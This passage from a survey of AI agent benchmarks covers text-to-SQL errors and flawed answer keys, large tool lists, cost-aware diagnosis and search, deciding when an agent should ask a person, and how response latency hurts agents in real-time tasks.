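Lei and colleagues then examined 300 failures. In 35.5% of them, the system analysed the data wrongly, for example by ranking results by the number of users instead of the share who returned. In 27.6%, it chose the wrong tables or columns. Another 8.3% involved faulty joins, partly because many of the databases don't record which columns link one table to another, so the system had to guess from their names.

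More documentation didn't always help. Lei and colleagues gave models the manual pages for the SQL functions that each task might need. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 5.68% to 5.85%, and o1-preview's fell from 12.60% to 9.51%. The models had probably learned most of this syntax in training, whereas a company's own definition of "active" is unlikely to be in any training set.

By the end of May 2026, the best result on XLANG Lab's leaderboard for *Spider 2.0-Snow* was 90.31%, by a system called Native mini. This version of *Spider 2.0* has 547 tasks, and the system receives prepared descriptions of the database. The original agent with o1-preview scores 23.58% on the same leaderboard.

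Better models account for only part of this rise. With the original agent, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 25.78%, barely above o1-preview. In two other companies' systems, the same model scored 38.39% and 61.43%. These systems may have provided better information about the databases, but they may also have allowed more attempts or more thorough checking. The correct answers are also public, so developers could have adjusted their systems to fit them.

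The answer keys are unreliable too. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) used an AI agent to look for errors in the questions and reference queries, and had human experts make the final decisions. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow tasks with public reference queries (62.8%). These counts include ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries.

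Many of the faulty reference queries run without error but return the wrong figure, as in the revenue example. One BIRD database can have several budget rows for a single event, but the annotators' queries didn't add them up. In another, a column separates schools from school districts, but it was described as "unuseful", so the annotators left it out and their queries mixed the two. Four Spider 2.0 queries ended a period at the first moment of its last day and so missed almost all of that day's records. In both benchmarks, the most common kind of error came from misunderstanding the data or the schema, even though skilled people had written and reviewed the queries.

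To measure how much such errors matter, Jin and Zhu took 100 random BIRD questions, corrected 48 and retested 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Another system fell from 56% to 52%, partly because its answers contained the same mistakes as the annotators'. BIRD's developers had already found errors in 2023. According to the benchmark's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, GPT-4's score rose from 46.35% to 49.15% on a cleaned set of development questions.

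Jin and Zhu checked the August 2025 version of the Spider 2.0 answer key, and its maintainers updated the reference queries that October. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that many of the tasks have several valid queries with different correct results, which is why the maintainers keep revising the evaluation. A score of 90.31% therefore shows that a system's answers closely match the current key, but it doesn't show how often the same system would be right about a company's own data, especially where nobody has prepared the descriptions.

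### When an agent has hundreds of tools

A company may connect an agent to many sources besides databases, each with its own tools. Before a model can use a tool, the program around it normally has to put the tool's name, purpose and required inputs in the prompt. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests models with 220 tools from 36 real Model Context Protocol servers. If each description took 200 tokens, they would take up 44,000 tokens. The 527 tools in *LiveMCPBench* (2025) would take up about 105,000, more than half of a 200,000-token context window, before the user had asked anything. The program has to send the descriptions again on each pass through the agent loop, so ten passes with the 527 tools would use over a million tokens, although providers may charge less for repeated text.

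Searching for tools on demand avoids most of this. The model starts with a single search tool, describes what it needs and receives, say, the five closest descriptions. These six descriptions, at 200 tokens each, take up 1,200 tokens, about 1% of what all 527 would take up. But the model needs an extra step to search, and the search can miss the right tool. If each search succeeds 90% of the time, the model finds all the tools for a task that requires three separate searches only 73% of the time.

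Test results differ on how much a long list of tools reduces accuracy. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested how well three small models chose the right tool for a request. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly 98.4% of the time when given 10 tools and 88.2% when given 100. Accuracy fell by about as much for the other two models.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared prompts that contained only the relevant tools with prompts that contained 128 tools, most of them irrelevant. With 128 tools, average accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points when models called tools in the usual way, by writing a structured request. It rose by 5.5 points when they wrote a short program to call the tools, mainly because a few models had struggled with strict rules about input types when they saw only the relevant tools. Each condition had just 31 test questions, so either change could easily be due to chance.

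The same study also had models look through files to find their tools. In that setup, adding irrelevant tools lowered every model's accuracy, by 32 points on average. Keeping tool descriptions out of the prompt saves tokens, but the model then has to find them, and browsing files seems to be a poor way to do that. A search tool that ranks descriptions might work better. Even so, finding the right tool was the main obstacle when *LiveMCPBench* tested 12 models on 95 everyday tasks with its 527 tools.

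### Which failures stronger models have reduced

Researchers can find the cause of a wrong answer by supplying what the agent lacks, one piece at a time. *ToolMATH* (2026) does this for tools by testing a model with only the tools it needs, with those tools among 5 to 50 irrelevant ones, and with the irrelevant ones alone. Comparing the results separates the effect of a crowded list from that of a missing tool. In the revenue example, a researcher could repair the link table, then give the agent the finance department's definition. If the agent still returned $8.7 million because it counted $0.7 million twice, the cause would be its reasoning.

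Stronger models have improved most clearly in reasoning. *UniQL* (2026) tested several models on questions from BIRD, rewritten for Hive, a database system with its own version of SQL. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 36.18% correctly and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 59.58%. In the MongoDB tests with hints, 82.8% of Llama 3.1 70B's queries ran without error, compared with 98.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's.

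Nearly all of Opus's remaining errors were in queries that ran. Nguyen and colleagues examined 100 answers that the benchmark had marked wrong even though Opus had received hints. They judged 37 acceptable, for instance because the question allowed a different way of breaking a tie. Another 33 contained a wrong calculation, such as a wrong denominator or a failure to remove duplicates. Opus had misunderstood the hint in 12, and only four had invalid syntax.

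Stronger models have made less progress with undocumented meanings. Among the Claude models, hints raised scores by 17 points for Haiku and only 13 for Opus, perhaps because Opus could work out more of the missing facts. But Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each gained at least 17 points from a short document about a retailer's data. When the data support two definitions of "active", even a perfect reasoner has to ask which one applies or report both figures. BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow score only the result of a query, so a model gets no credit for asking.

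No model can recover a record that is missing from every source it can access. Nguyen and colleagues tried an automatic method for converting the BIRD databases to MongoDB. It failed completely on 6 of 21 databases, and on another it silently dropped 25.9% of the rows because those rows referred to records that no longer existed. A stronger agent might notice the missing rows by comparing row counts, but it would need access to the original database to restore them.

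Stronger models can, however, help people connect the sources. Nguyen and colleagues had a coding agent design the new databases, transfer the data and write checks that compared the results with the originals. The agent often left out a few fields, which the checks and a human reviewer had to catch. In the end, all 21 databases were transferred without loss. For 11 of them, the reviewer estimated that designing and checking the structure took an average of about 27 minutes of human work per database.

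## Experiments in which the agent pays for information

In the experiments described so far, researchers counted an agent's searches and tokens but rarely made it weigh them against the value of a better answer. An agent that pays for evidence has to decide what to buy and when to stop, as in Weitzman's Pandora's box problem. In several recent experiments, researchers put a price on medical tests, searches, tools or a person's time and measured how well agents spent.

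### A diagnostic test with prices

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark. The diagnostician, a model or a physician, starts with a summary of two or three sentences. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs haven't helped. The diagnostician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

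A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. It returns the result of a specific blood count but rejects a vague request for "blood work", and it doesn't interpret results or offer hints. A series of questions counts as one visit, which costs $300 and ends when the diagnostician orders a test. Test prices come from a list that a large US health system published in 2023.

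Another model then scores the diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. When physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the model about five, and in four of those they thought the model was too strict.

| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
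| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with orchestrator, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with orchestrator, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with orchestrator, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

GPT-4o spent slightly less than the physicians and was right two and a half times as often, so the amount spent doesn't explain the difference. Among the models, the more accurate ones tended to spend more. Nori and colleagues suggest that weaker models generated too few possible diagnoses and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the right one. But a stronger model also reasons better about the results, so this pattern can't show how much of its accuracy came from the extra tests.

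The rows for o3 can be compared more directly, because the model, the gatekeeper and the prices stay the same. Adding Microsoft's orchestrator, a program that organises how the model chooses its tests, cut the cost by about 70% without lowering accuracy.

### How the orchestrator chooses tests

The orchestrator has one model play five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses, and the third looks for contrary evidence and proposes tests that could refute the leading diagnosis. The fourth suggests cheaper ways to get the same information and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help. The fifth checks the names of the tests and whether the reasoning is consistent. The panel debates, then asks questions, orders tests or, if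 certain enough, gives its diagnosis. In the version with a limited budget, the panel also sees an estimated price before each order and can cancel it.

The doctors' roles loosely match the parts of a value-of-information calculation: the probabilities, how informative each test is, and how much it costs. The panel tries to tell diagnoses apart, but a test is valuable to the patient only if it could change the treatment. If two diseases call for the same drug, a $2,000 test to distinguish them may raise the benchmark score without helping the patient.

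In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the orchestrator, o3 kept focusing on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. With the orchestrator, the panel considered from the start that the patient might have swallowed something on the ward, and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a test for toxic alcohols supported the answer, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

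Nori and colleagues also ran the orchestrator with less information. In the "instant answer" condition, it has to diagnose from the opening summary alone, so its accuracy depends on that summary and what the model learned in training. In the "question only" condition, it can question the patient but can't order tests, so the only cost is one visit. Both conditions are at the cheap end of a range in which accuracy rises with spending.

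Removing the single panel's budget raises accuracy by 2.0 percentage points and adds $2,338 to the cost of each case, or about $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. Running several panels and having another panel choose the best answer raises accuracy by 5.6 points over the budgeted version and adds $4,787 per case, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. A hospital choosing only between these three versions should keep the budget if it values a correct diagnosis at less than $85,000, and otherwise pay for several panels.

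Waiting for each result before ordering the next test also saves money. On the 56 most recent cases, the orchestrator diagnosed 83.9% correctly whether it ordered tests in batches or one at a time, but the average cost was $5,084 with batches and $3,991 with single tests. Nori and colleagues still used batches for their main results, because real patients would have to return for each separate test and wait longer for an answer, a delay that the benchmark's cost figures don't include.

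The orchestrator raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 points. o3's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 81.9%, a gain small enough to be due to chance, but its saving on tests was too large for chance to explain. A model that already orders the right tests can gain little accuracy from better choices, but it can still save money by ordering fewer unnecessary tests.

### Unusual cases and invented findings

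The physicians' 20% accuracy is a poor estimate of how often patients get the right diagnosis. The 21 participants were general practitioners and hospital generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists. Nori and colleagues also barred them from using search engines or language models, because a search could have turned up the published cases and their answers. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, and the best diagnosed 41% correctly.

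The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for the models cover all 304. The models tended to do better on the recent cases than on the full set, so this difference doesn't explain their advantage. Most of the recent cases appeared after the developers had collected the models' training data, so the models probably hadn't been trained on the published answers.

Journals publish cases because they are difficult or instructive, and none of these patients was healthy. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often an agent would diagnose a disease in someone who doesn't have one. An agent that does well on rare diseases might order many needless tests for a patient with an ordinary cough.

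When a diagnostician orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials, it returned "Not Available" instead. Nori and colleagues changed this because it revealed which tests the patient's real doctors had thought unnecessary. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, real and invented, flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

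Even so, the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it invents a result, so its results may point to the right disease more reliably than real tests do. In a transcript that Nori and colleagues published, the panel investigates a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness. A blood test counts against one disease, and a biopsy and leg X-rays then point strongly to another, Erdheim-Chester disease. The gatekeeper invented all three results. A real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue, and the agent would then have to decide whether to pay for another.

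*Safe to Stop?* (2026) avoids this problem by using only findings from patients' records. It covers 1,834 episodes of abdominal pain with nine groups of diagnoses, including common ones such as appendicitis and pain with no specific cause. The records contain results only for tests the patients had, so the benchmark can compare rules for when to stop testing within a given series but can't estimate how a different test would have changed the patient's later care.

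A later test of Microsoft's orchestrator on other cases was less favourable. *GraphDx* (2026), which proposes a competing system, reports that the orchestrator spent $2,460 per case with the model DeepSeek-V3, close to its spending with o3 in Microsoft's budgeted version. On MIMIC-IV, a collection of real hospital records, it spent $1,497, compared with $340 for the competing system. With the smaller Llama 3.3, its diagnostic score fell from 8.05 to 5.38. The developers of a competing system aren't neutral, but the results suggest that the orchestrator's savings depend on the model and the kind of case.

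### When another search is worth its tokens

In the diagnostic benchmark, running the model costs roughly 15 cents per case, which is negligible next to the cost of the tests. When an agent searches the web, however, the tokens it uses to read the results can be the main cost. *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) measured the benefit of further search by running the same agent from the same saved point with and without it.

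In one branch, the agent has to answer from what it has already seen, while in the other it can first make up to three more searches. Ning and colleagues ran each branch four times because a model's answer to the same question can vary between attempts. The agent used a DeepSeek model, and most of the questions required it to combine facts from several Wikipedia pages.

On the 400-question test, permission to search raised the share of correct answers from 69.38% to 73.56%, and the average number of tokens from 1,069 to 6,829. The agent therefore used 5,760 extra tokens to gain 4.18 percentage points. If λ is the price of a thousand tokens as a fraction of the value of a correct answer, search pays on average only if

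5.76 × λ < 0.0418, or λ < 0.0073

Search pays only if a thousand tokens cost less than about 0.7% of what a correct answer is worth. At $1 per million tokens, the extra tokens cost about 0.6 cents per question, so a correct answer must be worth more than 14 cents. At $10 per million, it must be worth more than $1.38. Any fee for the search engine would raise both minimums.

This break-even price applies to questions that the model can mostly answer from its training, and would be higher for questions that depend on search, such as those in BrowseComp-Plus. An audit of the answer key found that the source pages fully supported only 270 of the 400 reference answers and contradicted 18. But search raised accuracy by a similar amount, 5.7 points, on another 1,632 questions whose sources Ning and colleagues checked before using them.

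The gain varied widely across those 1,632 questions, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points. Ning and colleagues compared repeated runs to remove chance differences between runs from this figure statistically. A similar spread could arise if search turned one wrong answer in 18 questions into a right one and made no difference to the rest, which would give an average gain of 5.6 points and a standard deviation of about 23. In that case, an agent that could recognise which questions were worth searching for would get the full benefit with a small fraction of the tokens.

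None of the methods that Ning and colleagues tested could predict well how much search would improve the agent's chance of success on a given question. They first had a model estimate its chance of success with and without search. The difference between the two estimates predicted the gain less accurately than assuming the same average gain for every question. Correcting the estimates with results from 120 earlier questions made them much better at predicting whether the agent would succeed, but only about as accurate as the average at predicting the gain. The best predictor of the gain used the type of question and the number of facts to combine, and it explained only 1.5% of the variation. Similar predictors trained on up to 1,100 questions explained less than 1%.

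Search helps most when the agent lacks a fact, can find it and knows how to use it. Harder questions therefore do not necessarily gain more from search. An agent may fail on a hard question whether or not it searches, and search adds nothing when the agent already answers correctly every time.

Better predictions would improve the choice of branch. At a token price of λ = 0.005, Ning and colleagues gave a selection program the graded results of two trial runs of each branch. It scored 2.49 points higher than the best fixed policy, after subtracting token costs but not the cost of the trials. Nearly all of this advantage came from knowing the gains, and knowing how many tokens each question would use added almost nothing.

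A real agent would have to spend tokens on its trial answers, and it wouldn't be told whether they were correct. Ning and colleagues tested a practical rule in which the agent answers twice without searching and searches only if the answers differ. The two answers agreed 65% of the time. Compared with always searching, the rule saved 3,451 tokens per question by skipping searches but used 2,210 on the trial answers, and accuracy fell by 1.87 points. With tokens counted at the same price, the net result was 1.25 points worse than always searching. It would have been slightly worse even if the trial answers had been free, because an agent can give the same wrong answer twice and so skip a search it needed.

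### When to stop adding or calling tools

An operator can also limit costs before an agent starts, by giving it fewer tools. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, developed a method for deciding how many to provide. A separate program ranks the available tools by relevance to the task, and the method goes down the list and chooses where to stop. For a set of tools A, the payoff is

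U(A) = 1 − λ × (total cost of A) if A contains every tool the task needs, and −λ × (total cost of A) if it doesn't

An agent can stop too soon if it adds the next tool only when that tool raises the chance of having a complete set by enough to cover its cost. If a task needs two more tools, neither is useful without the other, so adding just one never seems worthwhile. Weitzman's rule doesn't cover such combinations either. Feng and colleagues instead trained a small program to compare stopping now with stopping at the best later point on the list. In training, they weighted each mistake by the payoff it would lose.

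They tested the method on 1,343 tasks in five domains, focusing on 67 customer-service tasks for an online shop. When each tool cost 0.12, the method chose an average of 4.34 tools per task and earned a payoff of 0.400. Giving every task the same number of tools earned at most 0.300, with five tools. By these figures, the chosen tools were sufficient for about 92% of the tasks, compared with 90% for the top five. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving out tools that the task didn't need.

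Feng and colleagues then had agents carry out the shop tasks. The agents completed 67% of them with an average of 4.4 tools for reading information and 58% with all seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing a necessary tool did much more harm, reducing completion from 67% for agents with exactly the tools they needed to 24%. When tools are cheap, an operator should therefore include those that might be needed. The method also chooses the set before any tool runs, so it can't add one when an early result shows that the agent needs it.

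Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, made the decision separately for each tool call. Their agents answer questions about images, using tools that read text or detect objects. The researchers asked the agent for its best answer before and after each of 15,782 calls. The call corrected a wrong answer in 11.8% of cases, made a right one wrong in 9.9% and left the answer unchanged in the other 78.3%. Some calls that didn't change the answer immediately may have helped the agent later, which this method can't detect.

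Liu and colleagues trained a small program to block calls that seemed unlikely to help, based on the agent's work so far and the proposed call. In tests with two models, the program cut token costs by 31% to 36% while average accuracy stayed about the same. With one model, calls per question fell from 2.73 to 1.02.

Information can't make an agent's answers worse if the agent uses it correctly, so the spoiled answers suggest a problem with how agents interpret tool results. In a controlled test, Liu and colleagues told an agent that an object detector had found nothing, although the object was in the image. On average, the agent then gave a 14% probability that the object was visible, compared with 99% when the reported result was correct. Telling the agent to distrust tools that contradicted what it saw raised the average only to 46%. Blocking a misleading tool call can therefore prevent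 a wrong answer as well as save tokens.

### When to ask a person

When nobody has recorded a fact, an agent may have to ask someone who knows it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled the choice of whether to ask for several agents that work for the same person. In their main example, a manager has one agent for each of several purchases. An agent doesn't know the longest delivery time the manager will accept. The limit may be in the records of earlier orders, or the manager may never have written it down. In each period, the agent can search the records or do other work, such as comparing prices, and it can also send the manager a question. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

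A failed search makes the next one less promising. If the limit is in the records with probability p, and a search finds it there with probability α, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance of success is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and only 4% for the fifth. Suppose the agent has asked the manager, has no other work left and is waiting for an answer. While the manager is away, it should keep searching as long as

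q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

Here c is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the manager's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, and a is the probability that the manager is available in a given period. If w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the left-hand side is 3q(k), and the agent should give up after five failed searches. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question.

An agent may do better to ask its manager sooner when it has other work to do. If it still has prices to compare, it can ask at once and compare them until the answer comes, whereas searching first would delay that work. With nothing else to do, it would waste time waiting, so it may do better to search first. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the probability that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one more unit of work. Frequent questions may therefore be a good use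 of the manager's time.

When several agents share a manager, the order in which the manager should answer their questions depends on all the agents. In one example, the first agent has an urgent task, but the answer it needs is probably in the records. The second agent's task is less urgent, and its answer probably isn't in the records. With only these two agents, the manager should answer the first one first. If a third agent joins whose answer only the manager knows, the manager should start with the second agent instead. The first agent can search the records in the meantime and will probably find its answer, which leaves the manager free to answer the third.

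Wang and colleagues developed a policy that accounts for these delays. It estimates how much one question delays the others by comparing the cost of each task alone with the cost of each pair of tasks that share the manager. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy cost 0.07% more on average than the best possible plan. It cost 18% less than always asking and 29% less than searching once before asking.

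They then had an OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, do the work, while a script played the manager. Each agent had to find the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver in time. When the manager was always available and searches were expensive, asking the manager every question without searching cost the same as the new policy, 13.4 units for a set of four tasks. Searching once before asking raised the cost to 25.3 units.

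Coordination helped when the manager was available in only a quarter of the periods and a search cost 1.5. A search had a 24% chance of success. For one agent with no other work, success would save an average wait of four periods plus 0.5 for the manager's time, so a search was worth only 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08. If another agent was waiting behind it, success would save that agent about four periods too, raising the value to about 2.04. A policy that considered each agent separately never searched in this setting. The coordinated policy searched 3.6 times per set of four tasks and reduced costs by an average of 11.2%. Costs varied widely across the ten sets, depending on when the manager was available, but the model predicted a similar saving of 9.4%.

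The agents in this experiment recognised every successful search, and the scripted manager always gave the right answer. Wang and colleagues also assume that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed, although SearchHorizonBench found the benefit of search hard to predict. Their agents cannot guess, whereas a real agent could assume a typical delivery limit, continue with the purchase and correct any mistake later. This would be cheaper than asking if the guess was usually right and mistakes were easy to undo.

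## Experiments in which the world keeps moving while the agent works

Most tests of AI agents don't show the effects of latency because their simulated world stands still while the agent thinks. The documents in BrowseComp-Plus don't change during a search, so an agent can get full marks whether it answers in ten seconds or an hour. According to Meta's paper *ARE* (2025), the widely used benchmarks τ-bench (simulated customer service) and SWE-bench (programming) also pause while the agent works. In Vending-Bench, a simulated business, time advances only when the agent acts, and the agent learns of all new purchases once each simulated morning.

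Pausing the world while the agent works lets researchers judge its decisions separately from the speed of the computers that run the model. But it can overstate how well the agent would perform in practice in any job with deadlines. In the faulty-machine example, delay alone cut the value of an accurate sensor from $102 to $12.

Some benchmarks can run the same task with the clock either running or paused while the model works. In *GPTNT* (2026), models cooperate to defuse a simulated bomb. By default, the bomb's timer keeps running while a model writes, so a long message uses up time. In the alternative mode, the timer stops while the model writes and then advances by a fixed amount per turn. Comparing a model's results in the two modes helps to show how much its slowness hurts its performance.

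### A simulated phone with a running clock

ARE (Agents Research Environments) is software for building simulated worlds that change whether or not the agent acts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of the same name that uses ARE to simulate smartphones, each with 12 apps and 101 tools for operating them. Each phone belongs to an invented person and contains at least 400,000 tokens of messages, contacts and other records.

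Some events are scheduled, while others result from the agent's actions, such as a friend replying to its message. Before each pass through the agent loop, the program adds notifications of new events to the prompt. An agent with nothing to do can wait for a set time or for the next notification, and the simulation then skips ahead.

Gaia2 has 160 scenarios that test timing. In one, the agent has to ask the colleagues the user is meeting who will order the taxi, then order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. An action is on time if it comes no more than 5 seconds before or 25 seconds after it is due. An action that should immediately follow an event is due 2 seconds after it, so the agent has 27 seconds to notice the event, decide and act. A program compares the agent's actions with a list that human annotators prepared. On 450 hand-labelled runs, the program's verdicts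 agreed with the human labels 98% of the time.

Froger and colleagues ran the timed scenarios in two modes. In the default mode, the simulated clock stops during each request to the model, then jumps forward by the time the model took to generate its response. This has nearly the same effect as a clock that never stops, but it leaves out delays caused by server failures. In the "instant" mode, every action takes one simulated second, however long the model took.

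| Model | Default mode | One second per action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | 26.7% |

GPT-5 missed every deadline and completed none of the 160 scenarios in the default mode, which counts a model's thinking time. It completed about 55 in the instant mode, which doesn't. Claude 4 Sonnet, which responds faster, completed about 13 in the default mode and 43 in the instant mode. An operator who had tested the two models only in the instant mode would have chosen GPT-5.

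Both models still failed most scenarios in the instant mode, so slowness wasn't their only problem. Some scenarios require several actions at almost the same moment, which was difficult or impossible because the scaffold allowed only one tool call at a time.

### Why stronger reasoners missed more deadlines

Like gpt-oss-20B, GPT-5 has several reasoning settings, so researchers can vary the amount of reasoning without changing the model. On Gaia2, higher settings improved GPT-5's results on search tasks and on execution tasks, which require long series of actions, but worsened its results on timed tasks.

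| GPT-5 setting | Search | Execution | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 26.2% | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 64.2% | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 79.6% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The delays add up because the model reasons again before each action. If responding to an event takes four tool calls and the model spends 10 seconds on each, the last action comes after 40 seconds. That is 13 seconds too late for a task the agent should do immediately, even if every decision was right.

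More reasoning doesn't always delay an agent. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 8.5% on the timed tasks with extended reasoning and 8.1% without it. With extended reasoning, it wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps.

Slow responses can also matter in tasks that don't specify a deadline. When Meta's researchers limited each task to 30 minutes, GPT-5 with high reasoning lost about 10 points on the execution tasks and 20 on the search tasks.

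When tasks run in real time, the score depends on the servers as well as the model, so the same model would meet more deadlines on faster hardware. Meta's researchers also tried running the tasks this way through other companies' services and got lower scores, largely because the services limited how often an agent could send requests. They left these results out because they couldn't reproduce them reliably.

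*Realtime-Bench* (2026) measures time in tokens. Each token a model writes moves the simulated clock forward by the same amount, whoever runs the model. This makes comparisons between providers fairer, but a small model gets no credit for writing each token faster than a large one. An operator with a real deadline would still need to measure time in seconds.

### Newer models in games that keep running

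The published Gaia2 scores are for older models. In June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* had no entry later than September 2025, and the best score on the timed tasks was still 8.5%. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual version for testing newer agents, omits the timed tasks. The best evidence on 2026 models comes from games.

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) introduces 100 small games that an agent sees through screenshots and plays with a mouse and keyboard. In one, the agent has to enter a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving. The researchers can run a game at its normal speed, slow it down, or freeze it until the agent acts.

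At normal speed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 9% of the games at the highest reasoning setting tested. It won 57% when the games ran 64 times slower and 75% when they paused. At the slower speed, a 12.8-second response takes up only 0.2 seconds of game time. The games, controls and model were the same throughout, so the 66-point difference between normal speed and pausing comes from the time available. The 25% that Astra lost even with pauses must have been hard for other reasons.

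Aggarwal and Welleck also made a version of each game that doesn't require quick reactions. Claude Opus 5.5 won 57% of these and 5% of the originals. Raising Astra's reasoning from low to the highest level increased its score from 58% to 66% on the easier versions, but only from 8% to 9% on the originals, a difference of one game.

Astra did much better when it could write programs to play for it, winning 31% of the games at normal speed. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found the keys in a screenshot and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Claude's laser-alignment program worked similarly. In both cases, the model did the slow reasoning beforehand and left the fast actions to ordinary software. This approach depends on the model anticipating what the program will encounter.

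The games were chosen to make speed matter. AI agents checked each one for shortcuts that would let a player avoid acting in real time, and the designers had to fix any they found. Gaia2's 27-second limit is much looser, so current models could do far better on its timed tasks than they do in these games.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a slow model with a fast one in six types of game, including Snake and Tetris. The slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, took about 19 seconds per response. The fast one, Jev, chooses from a list of possible actions in about half a second. Both received text descriptions of the game, and their scores measured progress from 0 to 100.

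GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types when the games paused for each response. When they kept running, it averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol also cost 46 times as much per task. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model chose it, but the response took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667. The snake had moved one square further by the time it turned, so it hit an obstacle and died.

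Speed alone wasn't enough to play well. A model that answered in a quarter of a second scored 7.42, while a larger model that took 0.82 seconds got the best score, 16.62. General language models promoted for their speed were slower than both. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed took 1.6 seconds and scored 5.95, and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash took 7.7 seconds and scored 2.44.

Pan and colleagues then used the slow model to teach the fast one. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried other moves in paused copies of the games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose to 24.19, and it improved in all six types of game. Jev did not call GPT-6.1-sol while playing. The same instructions raised the average scores of three other models.

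Training may also be part of the problem. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) attributes agents' poor results to having learned only in environments that pause for them. It proposes training them with a clock that runs slowly at first and then faster. If this explanation is right, training could close some of the gap without faster hardware.

### Planning around known delays

*Robotouille*, a kitchen simulation published in February 2025, has a set of "asynchronous" tasks with built-in delays for cooking, frying, filling a pot and boiling water. These tasks test how well an agent plans around the delays, for example by cutting vegetables while water boils.

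*Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) tests Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, on these tasks. The model completed 31% of attempts with an ordinary agent loop and none when it had to write its whole plan in advance. With two versions of the paper's own planning method, it completed 72% and 82%.

The test limited the number of steps an agent could take, so the results measure how well it planned, not how quickly it responded. Better planning helped a great deal even when the model stayed the same. But the tasks are also long, so the delays may not be the main reason the ordinary loop failed so often.

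### Parallel tool calls

An agent can also save time by making several tool calls at once. Suppose it needs to check five colleagues' calendars. If the model takes 10 seconds to write each request and each lookup takes 2 seconds, checking them one at a time takes 60 seconds. With parallel tool calls, the model writes all five requests in one response and the program sends them together. If this longer response takes 14 seconds to write, the agent has all five calendars after 16 seconds. Most of the saving comes from running the model once instead of five times. If each request depends on the previous result, the agent saves no time, as Amdahl's law implies.

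Froger and colleagues compared parallel calls with one call at a time on Gaia2's execution tasks. The last two columns show how parallel calls changed the average time per task and the number of tokens the model wrote.

| Model | One call at a time | Parallel calls | Change in time | Change in tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 51.7% | −435 s | −5,109 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 59.7% | −68 s | −345 |
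| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 34.9% | −64 s | −160 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8% | 7.5% | +71 s | +1,786 |

With parallel calls, GPT-5 at low reasoning finished each task more than seven minutes sooner and did about as well. The comparison didn't control for the number of tokens, but the three stronger configurations wrote fewer tokens with parallel calls, so extra computation can't explain why they were faster. Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest model, became slower and less accurate.

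Parallel calls made little difference to scores on the timed tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet saved 8 seconds per task and scored 9.5% instead of 8.1%. GPT-5 with low reasoning saved 207 seconds but scored 1.0% instead of 2.3%. Both score changes are small enough to be due to chance.

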